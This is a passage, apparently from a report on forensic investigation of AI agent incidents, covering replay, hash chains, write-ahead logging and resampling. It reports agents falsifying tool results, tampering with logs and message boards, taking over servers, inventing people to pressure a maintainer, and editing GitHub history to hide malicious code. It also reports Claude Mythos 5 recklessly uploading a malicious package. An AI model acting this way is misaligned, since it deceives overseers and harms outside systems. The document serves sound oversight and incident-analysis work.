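The investigators also asked OpenAI for the exact times of 20 actions. The times for the ten actions where the agent had seen a clock were right to within a few seconds, and the estimated times for the other ten were right to within a few minutes. This suggests that times are typically about right, but 20 actions are too few to reveal rare large errors, and METR expects some times near the start or end of a run to be wrong by hours. One apparent case of tampering seemed to predate the message board, which the investigators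 think is a mistake, perhaps in the time or in the order of the transcript.

OpenAI retrieved the 20 exact times, so at least some of this information existed outside the transcripts. System R's journal timestamped its records in 1981. A harness could timestamp every tool call with almost no overhead, and doing so would have spared the investigators most of this work.

### Falsified tool calls

Even a complete transcript with exact times can be untrue. METR found that agents had falsified some of the recorded tool calls in about 7 percent of the transcripts (at least 96), so those transcripts did not match what had happened. All the cases it found were small tests and easy to spot. It looked for subtler or more extensive falsification and found none, but it could not rule it out, because skilful falsification may leave no trace in the transcript.

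The count of 96 is probably too low. The investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, and the agents made errors. An early search for deception missed all the falsified tool calls, and the later search that counted them missed several cases the investigators already knew about.

METR has an indirect argument that it didn't miss anything much worse. Crude tests are far from falsification that erases all evidence of itself, so if agents had been close to achieving that, some cases of intermediate severity should have turned up. The investigators also saw no messages announcing such a success, though they didn't search for them thoroughly. The argument is fairly convincing for these agents, which shared their discoveries on a board the investigators could read. It would be much weaker for an agent that worked alone and didn't share its methods.

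The agents' preparations also remained visible. A reader who finds them can tell where in a transcript the tool results became doubtful, and doesn't have to discard the whole run.

OpenAI's account seems to conflict with these findings. In its technical report on the incident, published the same day, OpenAI acknowledges that models sometimes tried to erase or tamper with their outputs and message logs, but says that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate tool records affected "the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see". The investigators found falsified results in the transcripts that OpenAI had given them. They took those transcripts to be the real record, separate from the log files inside the containers, which agents could edit without affecting the transcripts.

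Both statements could be true if OpenAI's graders and monitors use other logs, or if OpenAI meant only that no agent had changed an entry after the system recorded it. Neither report settles this, and the investigators had not seen OpenAI's report before they published theirs. METR's finding is more specific. Until someone explains the discrepancy, it is a good reason not to accept a recorded tool result alone as proof.

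### Evidence from the company under investigation

OpenAI controlled much of what the investigators could examine. It set the period as 26 June to 13 July and agreed with them on seven questions. This scope left out the agents' use of message boards during training, which had begun in May, and their intrusion into OpenAI's own infrastructure, which continued after 13 July. It also left out how training had produced the behavior. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, and it limited direct quotations from the chains of thought to thirty. METR states at the front of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing else important to the conclusions.

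The investigators also could not use the main model, an internal research model that ran about 95 percent of the agents in the attack. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted it after the incident, and told the investigators that its own researchers could not use it either. OpenAI describes moving the saved versions into restricted storage, so the model still exists, but the investigators could not give it a recorded context and see how it responded.

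This fell short of what METR itself had recently asked for. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wanted outside investigators to be able to run every model involved, reconstruct the incident from complete transcripts or environments, interview staff, and search the training data for similar behavior. The investigators in this case got nearly complete transcripts and interviews with staff. Restricting access to a model that has just broken into another company is a sensible precaution, but it also prevents investigators from testing many explanations of why the model did so.

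Critics objected that three people had too little time for an incident of this size, and that the agreed scope excluded some of the most alarming events, such as the agents gaining control of OpenAI's servers. Some argued that nobody should call the investigation independent when the company could edit the report and decide whether to invite the same people back. One proposal was to give a neutral body the kind of access that air-crash investigators have, by law if necessary. Others pointed out that OpenAI had invited the team back twice when the first data was inadequate.

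METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, for the analysis. It admits that the risk of discouraging AI companies from inviting outsiders in future affected its judgment calls during drafting and redaction. It still stands by its conclusions, describes OpenAI as very forthcoming, and considers the investigation a strong precedent.

The critics are right about the scope, because even good data can't answer questions the investigators weren't allowed to ask. Their case against the findings within that scope is weaker. The investigators showed that their first set of transcripts was inadequate, and OpenAI replaced it with a far better one. However, they had to rely largely on OpenAI's attestation that the transcripts were unredacted. They noticed no sign of redaction, but they had no earlier copy to compare.

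### Hash chains

A hash chain allows an outsider to check whether a log has changed. Each record gets a hash, or fingerprint, that also depends on the fingerprint of the record before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, rᵢ)

Here rᵢ is record number i, hᵢ is its fingerprint, H is the hash function, and h₀ is a fixed starting value. Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta proposed linking records by their hashes in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (1991) to prevent people from backdating documents. Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey used a hash chain in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (1999), a design for logs on machines that an attacker might take over.

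Suppose the shop's journal has three records of the kettle refund, reduced to numbers: the price that the agent read (48), the amount it requested (4821) and the payment system's reference (7730). A toy hash function could multiply the previous fingerprint by 31, add the new record, divide by 997 and keep the remainder. Starting from 0, the second fingerprint is the remainder of 31 × 48 + 4821, which is 327. The last two columns show what happens if an employee later changes the requested amount to 48:

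| Record | Original value | Original fingerprint | Altered value | New fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price read | 48 | 48 | 48 | 48 |
| Amount requested | 4821 | 327 | 48 | 539 |
| Payment reference | 7730 | 918 | 7730 | 511 |

The employee left the third record alone, but its fingerprint changed because it depends on the second. If the shop had sent the number 918 to its accountant on the day of the refund, the accountant could now recompute the chain, get 511 and know that something was wrong. The accountant's copy is called an anchor. Without one, the chain proves very little, because an employee who controls the whole log can recompute every fingerprint and present 511 as the original.

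It is easy to change the toy function's input without changing the fingerprint. Changing 4821 to 3824, for example, leaves the fingerprint at 327. Cryptographers design real hash functions, such as SHA-256, to make such substitutes infeasible to find.

An anchor protects only the records that precede it. If the shop sends one fingerprint each evening, the employee has until evening to alter that day's records unnoticed. A mismatch also doesn't reveal who made the change or what the original value was, so the shop still needs a second copy of the records.

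Schneier and Kelsey add a secret key, which the machine uses to authenticate each entry. After each entry, the machine hashes the key to get a new one and deletes the old one. An intruder who steals the current key can forge later entries but can't recover the keys for earlier ones. Once an intruder controls the machine, the design can't ensure that new entries are accurate.

If the message board's server had chained its entries and sent a fingerprint to an outside party every hour, the investigators could have checked directly whether agents had altered the board. Some agents tried to edit or delete messages, and METR saw none succeed. But by 19 July agents had administrator access to the servers that ran the board, and OpenAI made the investigators' copy on 20 July. The investigators had no transcripts from the 19th, so they could not check what the agents had done with that access. They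 consider it unlikely that agents altered the board in any way that mattered, partly because the agents had little reason to.

The same chain would not have helped detect the falsified tool calls. The harness would have hashed a false result the same way as a true one, and the anchor would then have shown that the false result was unchanged. A chain also can't reveal an action that was never logged.

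### Recording an action before it runs

Actions are less likely to be missing from the record if the harness follows the write-ahead rule. If the agent may tamper with records, the harness should also save each request to a log on a separate system that accepts new entries but doesn't let the agent change or delete old ones.

For the refund, the harness would send "refund order 4821, amount 4821.00" to the log server and wait for confirmation and a sequence number. Only then would it call the payment system. It would log the result as a separate entry. If a reset wiped the agent's container between the two entries, the log would still hold a request without a result, and the investigator would know to ask the payment company what had happened. The drawback is that every action has to wait for the log server. If that server fails, the write-ahead rule requires the harness to stop the agent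 rather than let it act without a record.

Such a log would probably have preserved many of the requests that the container resets erased in the OpenAI runs. But an entry written in advance proves only what the agent asked for. It can't show that the same thing ran, and a program that an agent leaves running may act hours later without any new request. To find out what happened, investigators have to compare the log with records that someone else kept:

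| Agent's log | Payment company's ledger | What an investigator should suspect |
|---|---|---|
| Request for $4,821, accepted | $4,821 paid | Nothing wrong with the record, though the decision may still be a mistake |
| Request for $4,821, accepted | Nothing paid | A false result, or a payment that failed later |
| Request for $48, accepted | $4,821 paid | A false entry, or a fault between the harness and the payment system |
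| No request | $4,821 paid | A lost entry, or a route that the harness does not monitor |

The comparison works only if the agent can't alter both records. The message board was weak evidence because the agents eventually gained control of the servers it ran on. Hugging Face's own records were better evidence. The Decoder reports that the company's forensic analysis found roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days.

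Those records also helped identify the attacker. OpenAI says that on 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials in response to a break-in to its own systems. It had also found the name of OpenAI's package server and the same account at the outside service. Any one of these matches might have had another explanation, but together they were strong evidence that the two companies were investigating the same incident.

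OpenAI had started looking because security software flagged unusual account activity on 19 July, not because anyone had read a transcript. A security alert also prompted the investigation at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a test of hacking skills in which the agents had open internet access by design. On the morning of 28 July, security monitoring detected data leaving one of the test machines through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. The team running the test began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and soon found that the agent had submitted malicious code to a real open-source project on GitHub. AISI ended all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert.

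Staff then reviewed all 122 runs with automated transcript scans and expert reading. They found 19 actions outside the test's limits, in 10 runs. The agent behind the malicious code had also invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. Later experiments tried to explain this behavior.

The network traffic showed that something was wrong, but AISI could not have learned from it about the invented people or their purpose. That information was in the agent's transcript, which nobody had been checking during the run. The behavior had begun on 25 July, three days before the alert. AISI acknowledges that it relied on general security monitoring and had nothing designed to monitor the test as it ran. Detection also depended on how the agent connected. The agent had used Tor to get around some of GitHub's restrictions, and an ordinary connection to a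 permitted site might not have triggered an alert.

Outside records can also be misleading. When someone publicly challenged the malicious code, the agent edited its earlier activity on GitHub to make it look harmless. An investigator who saw only the edited page could have underestimated what the agent had done. They would have needed the transcript or GitHub's edit history to recover the original.

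## Playing back a recorded run

Software can use a complete and trustworthy journal of an agent's run to rebuild the run's state as it was at any moment and to play the run back, both without calling the model.

Rebuilding state means starting from a known beginning and applying the recorded events in order:

sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, eₜ)

Here sₜ is the current state, eₜ is the next recorded event, and f is the rule for how an event changes the state. In the kettle refund, the state could be the agent's context, which begins as the system prompt. f adds the first event, the customer's complaint, to the end of the context, and does the same with later events such as the order database's reply and the model's request to refund $4,821. If the harness compacts the context, f replaces the old messages with the recorded summary. An investigator can see what the context held at a given step by applying the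 events only up to that step.

Ordinary business software has long used this method. *Event Sourcing*, a description of the pattern for programmers, explains that software can start from a blank state and rerun events up to any chosen time. It can also replace a wrong event and work out what would have followed. *Agentic Configuration Management (ACM)* (2026) proves that rebuilding always gives the same result if f is deterministic and the starting state, the events and their order are the same. None of these conditions concerns the model, so f applies the request for $4,821 like any other event, whatever led the model to make it.

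In playback, the harness runs again from the start, but other software intercepts its calls to the model and the tools and returns the recorded outputs. The harness still assembles each context, reads each output and applies its own rules, so playback is a good way to find faults in the harness. If the model had output $48 and the harness had garbled this into $4,821, the harness would make the same error during playback, and a programmer could follow the code line by line as it did so.

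Neither method can show why the model produced its output. Playback of the kettle refund returns 4821.00 every time because that is the recorded value. It would do so even if the model, run again on the same context, produced 48.00 in 999 of 1,000 runs. A model can produce different outputs from the same input, so only re-execution can show how often the mistake recurs.

Software makers use "replay" for both playback and re-execution. In LangChain's *use time travel*, a manual page for the agent framework LangGraph, "replay" means resuming a run from a saved point and executing the later steps again, including model calls, which may return different results. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes a recording tool with four replay modes. One returns recorded model responses, two call a live model, and the fourth executes nothing and only lets a person step through the record.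 A company that says it replayed an incident and got the same result should say which kind of replay it used, because in playback the model's part of the result is bound to be the same.

### Rebuilding and branching a run in ActiveGraph

Most agent software keeps its state in memory, files and databases, and writes a separate log. ActiveGraph, an open-source system that Nakajima (2026) describes in *The Log is the Agent*, instead treats the log as the primary record and computes the state from it. *Springdrift* (2026) presents another agent system that derives its current state from files it only adds to.

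Each ActiveGraph event has an identifier, a type, its content, the time, the component that produced it and any earlier event that caused it. The software uses these events to build a graph of objects, such as companies and claims, and the relations between them. Pieces of code called behaviors run when particular changes occur in the graph. For instance, a behavior may call a model to look for an answer when a research question appears. Its actions become new events at the end of the log, which may trigger further behaviors.

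When a behavior calls a model, ActiveGraph computes a hash of the whole request, including the system prompt, the messages, the model's name, the tool definitions and the required output format. It stores the response under that hash. It does the same for tool calls, hashing the tool's name and arguments. During playback, the behavior builds its request again. If the hash matches a stored one, ActiveGraph returns the stored response.

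If the request has changed and no stored hash matches, permissive replay makes a fresh model call and records the answer in a new run. Strict replay instead compares the new events with the recorded ones and stops with an error at the first difference. An investigator who uses permissive replay has to check which outputs came from the record, because the new run may mix recorded and fresh ones.

Suppose the shop's harness writes the current time into the system prompt. On playback a week later, the time is different, so the hash is different too. Permissive replay would call the model again, which might now refund $48, and a careless reader could conclude the incident never happened. Strict replay would stop and identify the event.

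To avoid such mismatches, ActiveGraph forbids behaviors from reading the clock, drawing their own random numbers, contacting outside services except through the framework, or relying on shared data that changes between calls. Nothing checks the code for violations in advance. A behavior that breaks these rules runs normally the first time and fails only in strict replay, so a developer who first tries strict replay after an incident may learn too late that the record is insufficient.

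ActiveGraph can also branch a run. It copies the log up to a chosen event, lets the user change something, and continues live from there. In Nakajima's example, a user who changes a setting at step 150 of a 200-step run pays for no new model calls before that step. The software then lists the objects and relations that differ between the two runs. A single branch is not enough to support Nakajima's claim that this is an honest way to ask what would have happened if someone had done something differently, because the model runs live after the branching point and might have taken a different path without any change.

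The paper's example run researches three companies for an investor. It produced 671 events, with 103 model calls and 48 tool calls. A reader can trace a claim in the final memo, such as revenue growth of 28 percent, back to its source document and to the model request that produced it. Repeated runs gave identical logs, but all the model and tool responses came from files supplied with the software, so this tests the record-keeping and not a live agent.

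Nakajima measures no gain in task performance and doesn't claim one. ActiveGraph lacks the checkpoints that databases use to shorten recovery, so rebuilding the state of a run with a million events means processing every one.

### Testing a repair with cut-point replay

Full playback can't test a repair to a tool, because it returns the tool's recorded output without running the new code. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) solves this by running chosen steps live and replaying the rest from the record.

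Developers first mark the agent's boundaries, the points where it calls the model, calls a tool or chooses its next step. Each time a run crosses a boundary, Chronicle saves the input, the output and details such as the model version and sampling settings. It also numbers the crossings, so during playback the third model call in a loop receives the third recorded output. This helps when the model answers two identical requests differently, since a hash of the request alone couldn't tell the answers apart. If new code calls a recorded boundary more or fewer times than the old code did, playback stops with an error.

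In full replay, every boundary returns its recorded output. In cut-point replay, the developer picks boundaries that run live with new code. Suppose the shop responds to the kettle refund by adding a $500 cap to its refund tool. The test would go like this:

| Step | Original run | Cut-point replay |
|---|---|---|
| Order lookup | "4821 48.00 1 KETTLE" | Same text, from the record |
| Model's request | Refund $4,821 | Same request, from the record |
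| Refund tool | Pays $4,821 | New code compares 4,821 with 500 and refuses |
| Model's next output | Follows "Accepted" | Would follow a refusal, so the recorded output no longer fits |

The test passes if the tool refuses. The shop can rerun the test whenever someone edits the refund tool, in case the edit removed the cap.

The last row limits what the shop can conclude, because no recording shows what the model would have done after a refusal. It might have apologised to the customer, or it might have made ten refunds of $482.10, each below the cap. *RagHarnessDebugger* (2026), a paper on auditing changes to an agent's rules, counts a replay as supported only when the recorded outputs cover everything the changed path depends on. By that standard, the shop has shown that the cap blocks this request, but not that it would have prevented the loss.

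A cap would also miss smaller errors. If the kettle had been order 312, the agent might have refunded $312, which the cap would have allowed. A better tool would compare the refund amount with the price in the order record. Cut-point replay can test that too, because the journal recorded the price as 48.00.

Chawla and Koul built six small incidents to test the method, each with a model call, a tool call and a second model call. In one, the agent uses an order number as the refund amount, and the repair is a flat cap. In another, the agent mistakes a dollar amount for a number of shares and sells about $190,000 of stock when asked to sell about $1,000. The other four are an invoice in the wrong currency, an email to too many people, a payment to a substituted account and the deletion of a production file. In all six, the cut-point test failed the original code and passed both the repaired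 code and harmless edits. A baseline test that returned every recorded output failed all three versions, because the tool's code never ran.

They then made 192 small alterations to the repaired tools and counted how many changed a test's verdict. The cut-point tests caught 51, about a quarter, and the baseline caught none. Of the 141 alterations that the cut-point tests missed, 110 made no difference to the outcome on the recorded input. For example, changing the cap from "above $500" to "$500 or above" has no effect on a refund of $4,821. The other 31 still blocked the action but changed details that the tests were designed to ignore, such as a status label. No missed alteration let the recorded unsafe action through. One recording is thus a good test of one input, but the shop would need another to test a refund of exactly $500.

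Recording added about 23 microseconds per crossing, or 0.008 percent of a model call that takes 300 milliseconds. When Chawla and Koul timed a small real model on a laptop, they couldn't distinguish the delay from the normal variation between calls.

The evidence for the method itself is weaker. The models in the six incidents were simple programs that always gave the same output, and the same people wrote the incidents, the repairs and the tests. Chawla and Koul acknowledge both points and note that their examples have no loops, retries or multiple agents, the features that make real incidents hard to reproduce.

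In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a real model and 536 failed runs from three multi-agent systems doing web tasks. Their software played back each run to the step where human annotators had located the failure, then continued live. The played-back part matched the original exactly. The same failure recurred in 80.8 percent of attempts, compared with 68.0 percent when they reran the task from the beginning. The difference was about 10 percentage points when playback covered only two or three steps, and about 26 points when it covered nine or more.

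An AI judge decided whether two failures were the same, and a check of 72 of its judgments found five errors, all matches it had missed. The results suggest that playback also works in agents built on real models, but only for the part of the run that was recorded. After that, both the model and the outside world can change. In one case, Wikipedia had answered the original request normally but rejected the repeated one with a "too many requests" error.

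### Clocks, parallel calls and real side effects

Recording at marked boundaries misses information that reaches the code by another route. *Proof of Execution* (2026) sorts what a run depends on into three classes: calculations that always give the same result, things software can save a copy of, and unrecorded things that vary. Replay can't cover the last class, which includes clocks and databases that the code reads outside the marked boundaries.

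Such a dependency can let a bad repair pass the test. Suppose the refund tool also refuses refunds more than 30 days after purchase, and it reads the date from the computer's clock. Two months after the incident, a programmer accidentally deletes the $500 cap. The cut-point test still passes, because the tool now refuses the kettle refund for being too late. The tool might also look up the order in the live database and refuse because the shop has already refunded it. To prevent this, the developer has to treat the clock and the database as boundaries and record what they returned. The test should also check the reason for the refusal.

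Parallel calls cause a different problem. If an agent queries the order database and a delivery service at the same time, the replies may arrive in either order, and the order may affect what the model does next. Chronicle doesn't capture parallel tool calls, and its count of crossings doesn't detect a change in order if the number of calls stays the same. Luan and colleagues record the order of events and which events depended on which, and playback stops at the first request that doesn't match. Nakajima doesn't resolve how to order several simultaneous writers. That gap would matter if two of the shop's agents refunded the same order at once, because an investigator would need to know whether the second had checked before or after the first paid.

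The most serious hazard is that a replayed tool may act on the real world. A cut-point test of the old refund tool would pay the customer another $4,821 if the tool were still connected to the live payment system. Chawla and Koul recommend running destructive tools in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the environment where their actions do no harm.

Tools can also run live without the investigator intending it. Seyedkazemi Ardebili replayed ten recorded runs in the NovaFabric mode that returns recorded model responses. None called the model, but only two finished within five minutes. The other eight were stuck on steps outside the model, such as trying to connect to real machines. The software replaced the model's responses but had no working way to replace the tools' responses. If those machines had been reachable, the only protection would have been a separate safeguard, which replaces a tool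 with a dummy if the tool's recorded type of effect exceeds a permitted level.

The software's report was also wrong, listing the tool calls as served from the record when none had been. Seyedkazemi Ardebili has since fixed this reporting error. An investigator would do better to cut off network access before playback than to rely on the software's report of what it replaced.

### Organised and unorganised records

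A journal may hold everything needed for playback and still be hard to use. *Reliable Before Profitable* (Mao, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested this with QuantHarness, a system in which AI agents turn a written request into a trading strategy. A model called the Judge reviews the finished code, and the software then freezes the approved version so nobody can change it.

The test used 44 records from 30 tasks. In 16, the approved code went through unchanged. In the other 28, the researchers altered the code after the Judge approved it. The software caught the change in 14 of these. In the other 14, the researchers had switched off the relevant check, so the software froze the altered code.

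An AI auditor had to find 12 or 13 specific items in each record, such as the validation report and the approved code, and give the exact location and hash of each. It had at most twelve lookups and saw one of three versions of the record:

| Version of the record | Evidence recovered | Runs replayed |
|---|---|---|
| Organised | 100% | 44 of 44 |
| Same files, unorganised | 43.2% | 0 of 44 |
| Final files only | 27.6% | 0 of 44 |

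Replay here meant running the recovered code through the original checks and a test on past market data, then working out whether the software had frozen or blocked the right version. It used the Judge's recorded verdict instead of running the Judge again. Replay needed a complete set of files. With the unorganised files, the auditor found enough to assess the software's decision in six cases, but never enough to rerun the checks and the test.

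The organised and unorganised versions contained the same files in the same order, so the difference can't be due to the amount of data. But only the organised version had links between related files, an index by type of evidence, and a command that looked up several items at once. Because there were 12 or 13 items to find in twelve lookups, that command alone may account for much of the difference. Mao and colleagues accept that they tested the organisation and the search tools together.

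An investigator with unlimited lookups could probably find everything in the unorganised files. For those files, the test therefore measures how much work an investigation takes, and a zero doesn't mean that replay is impossible. The version with only the final files has a worse problem, because no amount of searching can recover an intermediate report that nobody kept.

Recording more can make a journal harder to use. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that saving every fragment of a model's output as it arrives produces thousands of events without showing clearly where the agent made a decision. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack had a similar problem with the split files on the message board. If the database reply, the model's output and the tool arguments in the shop's journal shared a step number, an investigator could retrieve all three together.

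### Whether an audit needs repetition

Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026) argue in *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* that an audit needs a traceable link from the input to the accepted result, but doesn't require anyone to repeat the run. Given the same state and input, an ordinary software process reaches the same next state, but a step that a model carries out may not. They would let that step vary, but control the point at which its result takes effect. Before the run, the developer fixes the conditions that a result must meet. The record then holds those conditions, the settings, the starting state, the path of the run, the results of the checks and the accepted result.

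The paper's example is a coding agent that has to make a payment service reject invalid bank account numbers. In the first run, the agent writes the validation code itself, and the process accepts the result because it meets all seven conditions. In the second, the agent uses an unapproved software library, so the process rejects the result. In the third, the agent produces different code from the first run, but the code passes the same tests and the process accepts it. An auditor can explain all three decisions from the record without reproducing the agent's code.

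Playing back a recorded run is convincing for approvals, but getting the same decision again does not show that the decision was right. Playback reproduces wrong decisions too, and a live agent can be consistently wrong. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) covers thousands of runs and reports no detectable correlation between how consistently agents decided and how accurate they were.

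The argument is weaker for incidents, because these often involve something that nobody thought to check. In an example from Mandl and colleagues, the requirements don't mention account numbers in lowercase letters, so one accepted version of the code may allow them while another rejects them. In the kettle case, the shop might have required that the order exist and that the money go to the customer who placed it. The refund of $4,821 meets both conditions, and the link from complaint to payment is unbroken. An investigator needs the 48.00 from the original run to test whether a new condition, such as a limit at the item's price, would have stopped the refund. Mandl and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't recover a property the developer left out, and they haven't tested the method in practice.

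The record includes the path of the run, but whether the run can be played back depends on how fully the developer records that path. Playback is possible if the record holds the exact inputs and outputs. A record of only the properties that seemed relevant beforehand amounts to a well-structured readable log.

Playback can also test whether a record is complete. A chain of links can look sound while whole categories of evidence are missing. In an early version of NovaFabric, the records of network calls, file changes and human approvals were empty in every real run, and the software reported no error. Seyedkazemi Ardebili noticed only after comparing the records with a list of what each run should have contained. Strict playback stops as soon as the code requests a model or tool response that isn't in the record, though it would not reveal a missing approval that the code never reads. A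 shop that regularly plays back a few ordinary refunds can find missing responses and fix the recording before an incident.

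## Running the model again to test why it acted

Playback never calls the model. To find out whether the model would request $4,821 again, an investigator has to give it the recorded context and let it produce a new output.

Investigators use exact re-execution to try to reproduce the model's original output word for word. In resampling, they run the model many times from the same point to measure how often an action recurs, then edit the context to see what changes that rate.

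If the recorded context and settings reproduce the recorded output exactly, it probably means that the journal holds everything that determined the output and that nobody has altered the entry since. But the match doesn't explain the refund. To learn whether the missing column headings mattered, the shop would have to add them and see how often the model still outputs a request for $4,821.

### Why identical inputs can give different outputs

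A model writes one token at a time. It computes a score for every possible next token, and the software turns the scores into probabilities and picks a token at random in proportion to them:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of candidate i, pᵢ is its probability and T is the temperature. Suppose the model has only two candidates for the refund amount, "4821" with a score of 2 and "48" with a score of 1. The software picks "4821" 73 percent of the time at a temperature of 1, and 81 percent of the time at the shop's setting of 0.7. This share approaches 100 percent as the temperature approaches zero, so at a setting of zero the software takes the candidate with the highest score.

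Temperature zero should therefore give the same text every time, but rounding often prevents this. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of an addition can depend on its order. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, then does the same after adding the second 4. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Real computers keep more digits, but a model's scores come from very long sums, so the order can still change them slightly. When two candidate tokens almost tie, that can change which one is chosen. The rest of the text can then differ too, because each new token becomes part of the context for the next.

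The order of the additions can depend on other people's requests. A server usually processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the software may split up its sums differently for a large batch than for a small one. The shop's request may therefore get slightly different scores when the server is busy than when it is quiet. A journal kept by the shop would not record what else was in the batch.

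Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, measured this effect in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). They asked a model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers agreed for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens, New York, and eight gave it as New York City. The most common complete answer appeared only 78 times. When they rewrote the software so that the batch no longer affected the order of additions, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, the change raised the time for 1,000 responses from 26 seconds to 42.

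The variation can affect both the wording of an answer and whether it is right. In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atıl and colleagues (2025) ran five models ten times on each of eight tasks, with settings that should have removed the randomness. Accuracy on the same task differed by up to 15 percentage points between runs.

A mismatch is therefore much weaker evidence than a match. If the shop re-executes the kettle refund and the model outputs a refund request for $48, the journal may still be accurate.

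### What must survive for a re-execution

To re-run the model exactly, an investigator needs the same weights, the same version of the inference software (the program that runs the model), and the same kind of hardware. The investigator also needs the original settings, including the temperature and any seed, though a seed can't help if rounding has changed the probabilities. The context must be complete, including any text the provider added and any summary that replaced earlier messages during compaction. Unless the software gives the same result in every batch, the investigator would also need the other requests in the original batch, which the provider would have to reconstruct from other customers' data.

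In the kettle case, the shop could keep the context and settings, but only the provider has the weights and the inference software. If the provider retires the model, the shop's journal is no longer enough to rerun the decision. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack could not re-execute most of the runs because OpenAI had restricted access to the model.

Resampling is less demanding because the investigator wants to see how the runs vary, so the original seed and batch aren't needed. It still requires the same weights and context, and enough runs to give a meaningful rate.

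Suppose the shop runs the refund context 100 times and the model asks for $4,821 in 45 of them. Another 100 runs would probably give a slightly different count. The usual measure of this sampling error is the standard error:

√(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.45 × 0.55 / 100) ≈ 0.05

Here p is the measured rate and n is the number of runs. The standard error is about 5 percentage points, so the true rate probably lies within two standard errors, between 35 and 55 percent.

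If the count falls to 5 after the shop adds column headings, chance is not a plausible explanation. Chance could plausibly explain a fall to only 38, because the difference between two such rates has a standard error of about 7 points. Halving that error takes four times as many runs.

Rare mistakes are harder to study. If the model makes an error once in 1,000 runs, there is a 90 percent chance that 100 runs will show none, and the investigator will have no errors to compare against when editing the context.

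### The package that Claude Mythos 5 uploaded

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) used resampling to revise the company's account of an incident. Anthropic had been testing its model Claude Mythos 5 on a hacking exercise against a fictional company. The instructions stated the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

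The agent read that one of the fictional company's users regularly installed a certain Python package. Nobody had registered the name on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. The agent decided to publish malicious code under that name and wait for the user to install it. It spent most of its 1,881 actions trying to open an account and upload the package. Fifteen outside systems installed the code. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that check new packages. One of these systems leaked its credentials, and the agent used them to enter its owner's live database. PyPI removed the package within an hour.

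In July, Anthropic had described this and two similar incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models. In its chain of thought, the agent had repeatedly called the internet a simulation, and Anthropic had inferred that the agent attacked real systems because it believed they were part of the exercise.

If the mistaken belief caused the attack, clearer signs that the systems were real should have made an attack less likely. The transcript alone isn't enough to test this, because it shows only what the agent did with the evidence it saw.

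Anthropic first checked how good that evidence was. It showed each tool output from the incident, on its own, to separate copies of Mythos 5 and asked whether the output came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79 percent of the outputs to be real. In its reasoning during the original run, the agent clearly labelled its evidence as real in only three places, or about 1 percent of its actions. It described the output as part of the simulation 72 percent of the time and didn't address the question in the rest.

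This comparison overstates the bias somewhat, because the separate copies had to answer the question, whereas the agent was working on a task. The agent had also read that it had no internet access, which was a legitimate reason to doubt signs of the outside world. Still, the agent grew less suspicious as the signs accumulated, when a careful reader of the same instructions would have grown more suspicious.

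Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the agent had settled on its plan, around action 70, about 88 percent of the answers acknowledged that they might. By action 250, this had fallen to about 15 percent. It dropped to nearly zero after the harness first compacted the context and stayed there while the agent published the package. After the second compaction, it jumped to about 40 percent. The model's answers thus depended partly on how the harness had summarised earlier events.

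The answers also varied with how Anthropic asked, so no single answer can serve as a record of what the model had believed. When Anthropic described the question as a private note that the operators would not read, the share of answers that acknowledged possible harm rose from 13 to 27 percent. When the model admitted a small chance of harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56 percent of cases and stopped or reduced its actions in 7 percent.

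### Evidence that changed the reasoning but not the action

The direct test of the July explanation was to edit the evidence. Anthropic resampled five turns from action 58, when the agent was still exploring, and from action 67, just before it committed to the upload. In some runs, Anthropic changed the preceding tool output to contain more signs of a real system, such as genuine certificate information. In others, it added signs of a simulation. The results at action 67 were as follows:

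| Evidence shown to the agent | Reasoning says the target may be real | Agent acts outside its sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| As in the incident | about 11% | about 45% |
| More signs of a real system | 88% | about 45% |
| More signs of a simulation | almost never | about 45% |

The edits greatly changed what the agent wrote about its surroundings but had little effect on what it did. At action 58, the rate of such actions was higher, between 74 and 89 percent, and the evidence again made no significant difference. In one run, the agent wrote that it might be looking at the real package index and that it was "proceeding regardless".

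A stronger edit did stop the agent from uploading the package by its original route in every run. Anthropic added one line to the tool output stating that the host was live on the public internet and was not a replica. In 22 percent of runs, the agent still looked for a simulated way to upload the package.

These results are hard to reconcile with the July account. If a sincere mistake had driven the attack, attacks should have been noticeably less common when 88 percent of runs acknowledged that the target might be real than when 11 percent did. But the last test shows that whether the target was real still mattered to the outcome. The agent recklessly carried on when the target was probably real, but gave up the original route when the tool output left no doubt.

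Anthropic now describes the agent's conduct as misaligned and attributes it to biased reasoning and recklessness. It says it should not have made such strong claims about what the model believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone. The configuration error is still part of the explanation, since the agent could not have reached PyPI without it.

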